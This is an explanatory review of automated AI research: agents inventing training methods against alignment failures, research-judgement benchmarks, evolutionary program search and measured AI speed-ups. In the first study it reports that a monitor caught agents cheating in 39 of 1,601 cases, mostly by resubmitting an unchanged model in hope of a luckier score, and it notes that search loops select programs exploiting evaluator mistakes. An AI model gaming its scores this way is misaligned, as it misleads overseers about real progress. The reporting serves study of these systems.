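An AI system can take over more of the research when people have already agreed on how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to invent training methods that reduce ten failures in small language models, such as deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

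Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier methods, wrote a short paper proposing a new method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the result and added it to the leaderboard, which served as an archive. The system is therefore close to evolutionary program search, but the agents themselves chose which earlier methods to build on.

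The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For each benchmark b, it was

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b),

so raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve the behaviour on every benchmark. In a test where the agents optimized only one, the improvement did not generalize.

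With this score, the best method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on each one, after 6.4 hours on average.

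The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, so this comparison does not show that the agents had better ideas than people. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison for this reason. It resembles comparing evolution with a single sample, with the researchers' proposals as the single sample.

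Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether people have to supply the ideas. They started 30 runs from a researcher's proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. So with a fixed evaluator, the agents did not need a person to choose their direction, but they did benefit from what people had written. Without the literature survey, they closed 20.7% of the gap on one failure, down from 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents also tended to settle on the dominant approach in the literature. When they worked on the model's tendency to give in to users' beliefs, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers.

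People had already turned each failure into several good tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a new or rare failure lacks a benchmark, and that each trial would be much slower for failures that appear only over days of work. A monitor also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. frmsaul (2026) makes the same distinction in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, arguing that people can hand over tasks with a numerical score but still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

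### Choosing between ideas without a score

A fully automated researcher would often have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this ability with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes only pairs of proposals for which they had a strong preference and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

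The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The models' scores are uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, which did no better. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

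The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would succeed. The experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, so judging proposals is hard for people too. Some of Fable 5's errors may also come from a narrow problem with pairs whose proposals address the same question. It agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which would leave only about four matches among the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when the question is the same, models pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answers it.

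Models show different weaknesses in other tests of research judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the researchers, more because they did not arrive at the same concrete approaches than because they missed the directions the researchers pursued. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the reverse in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions.

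The scoring method in *IdeaTaste* may explain part of this difference. It rewards proposals for resembling what people did, so it counts a better approach that nobody tried as a failure. The result also depends on how much people have decided beforehand. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about experiments on fixed research problems, found that the best model did better than human experts. Choosing an experiment that will raise a known score is a much narrower task than choosing which question to research.

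Broader tests on ordinary research work point to similar weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The proof of the 9/4 exponent had a similar weakness, since it used a major result about circuits with no mention of its importance.

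Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model with this bias replaced the evaluator in an evolutionary loop, the loop would select for whatever the model overrates, much as existing loops select programs that exploit mistakes in the evaluator.

### Whether inherited knowledge sets a ceiling

Even with a good judge, a system could not get far if its proposer could only repeat what people already know. David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton made this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which takes up the theme of "The Bitter Lesson". They expect systems that mainly imitate human data to stall, because new theorems and technologies lie beyond that data. They want AI systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Their example was AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000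 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also argued that if people rate an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system cannot discover strategies that the raters underestimate. An automated researcher trained to agree with the experts in *TASTE* would face this limit. Evolutionary program search mostly avoids it, because its evaluator runs each program and measures the result.

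It is less clear how much the proposer limits the search, because a loop that keeps each improvement can reach programs that its model would almost never write in one attempt. The model's inherited knowledge then determines how fast the search moves, and it limits what the search can reach only where a necessary step is so unlikely that nobody could pay for enough attempts.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, which suggests that any such ceiling is higher than many people expected. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the other. It states that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which almost none can. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*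 (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The proof is much better evidence of a new idea than anything in the studies of individual edits, where most structural changes recombined known methods. It also goes beyond the kind of problem FunSearch was built for. But it does not show where the ability came from. The model may have extended what it learned from human mathematics, or it may have learned from attempts at problems whose answers a computer could check, as Silver and Sutton recommend. People also supplied the question, which was more than twenty years old.

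### Proposers that learn from their own discoveries

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the model fixed during a search, so whatever it learns from earlier programs has to fit in the prompt. Later systems train the model as the search runs, using reinforcement learning to adjust its weights so that it is more likely to write programs like those that scored well. This tests the ceiling argument more directly, because the model can move away from its original prior.

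*ThetaEvolve* added such training to an AlphaEvolve-style loop. With it, an open model with only eight billion parameters improved the best known results for circle packing and for an autocorrelation inequality. Across two models and four problems, the loop did better with training than without it. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not been trained on. This is what one would expect if a model had learned something general about improving programs, and not only the answer to one problem.

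Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, presented a related system called TTT-Discover. They started from the observation that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, while a discovery needs only one outstanding program. Their method instead maximizes a quantity of the form

log E[exp(βR)],

where R is a program's score, E is the average over the model's samples, and β sets how strongly the best samples count. Suppose one model always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, at 0.5 against 0.1. With β = 10, however, the first gets 5 and the second about 7.7, so training favours the model that occasionally succeeds completely.

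TTT-Discover lowered the bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote faster kernels for graphics processors than earlier entrants in a programming competition. It used an open model and cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

These results are evidence against a fixed limit on the proposer's ability, but they don't show that the search can do without people to formulate the problem. Both systems started from models that had learned from human text, and both worked towards scores that people had defined. In the search on the uncertainty inequality, no amount of training could have produced a better result than the best function with four terms until people changed the formulation to allow eight. It is also unclear how much the training helps, since the method in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* did better without it.

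AIDE² (Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) changes the agent that runs the search. As Xu and colleagues describe it, a loop that rewrote its own code for about eight days produced an agent that returns to the best program with a new strategy, summarizes its history and keeps track of failures. People have thought of similar features, but the two that Xu and colleagues built into FlashEvolve brought no measurable gain over independent refinement. A system can therefore do some of the design of its own search, but improving that design may not bring the largest gains.

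Chen and colleagues went further and had a weaker model help train a stronger one. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten alignment failures, against 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples. The agent could improve a model more capable than itself, but it needed an audit whose scores separated better behaviour from worse.

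### AI assistance and the pace of research

AI research has already become faster. In its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment was based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

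All three views can explain this. Models may be contributing better ideas. They may also be writing code and running experiments faster, which lets researchers try more of their own ideas. If people choose the experiments and AI carries them out twice as fast, progress could double without any insight from the model. The estimate also covers progress on well-specified tasks, where even people who doubt the models have insight expect automated search to do well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the help consisted of ideas.

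A smaller experiment measured the effect of a better model more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

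Although this was a pilot with a single task, random assignment makes it better evidence of cause and effect than a company's overall pace. But the researchers chose the problem and the measure of success (running time) in advance, and people worked alongside both models. Testing whether progress stops when people stop supplying formulations would require an experiment that keeps the model the same and varies who chooses the problem and writes the evaluator.
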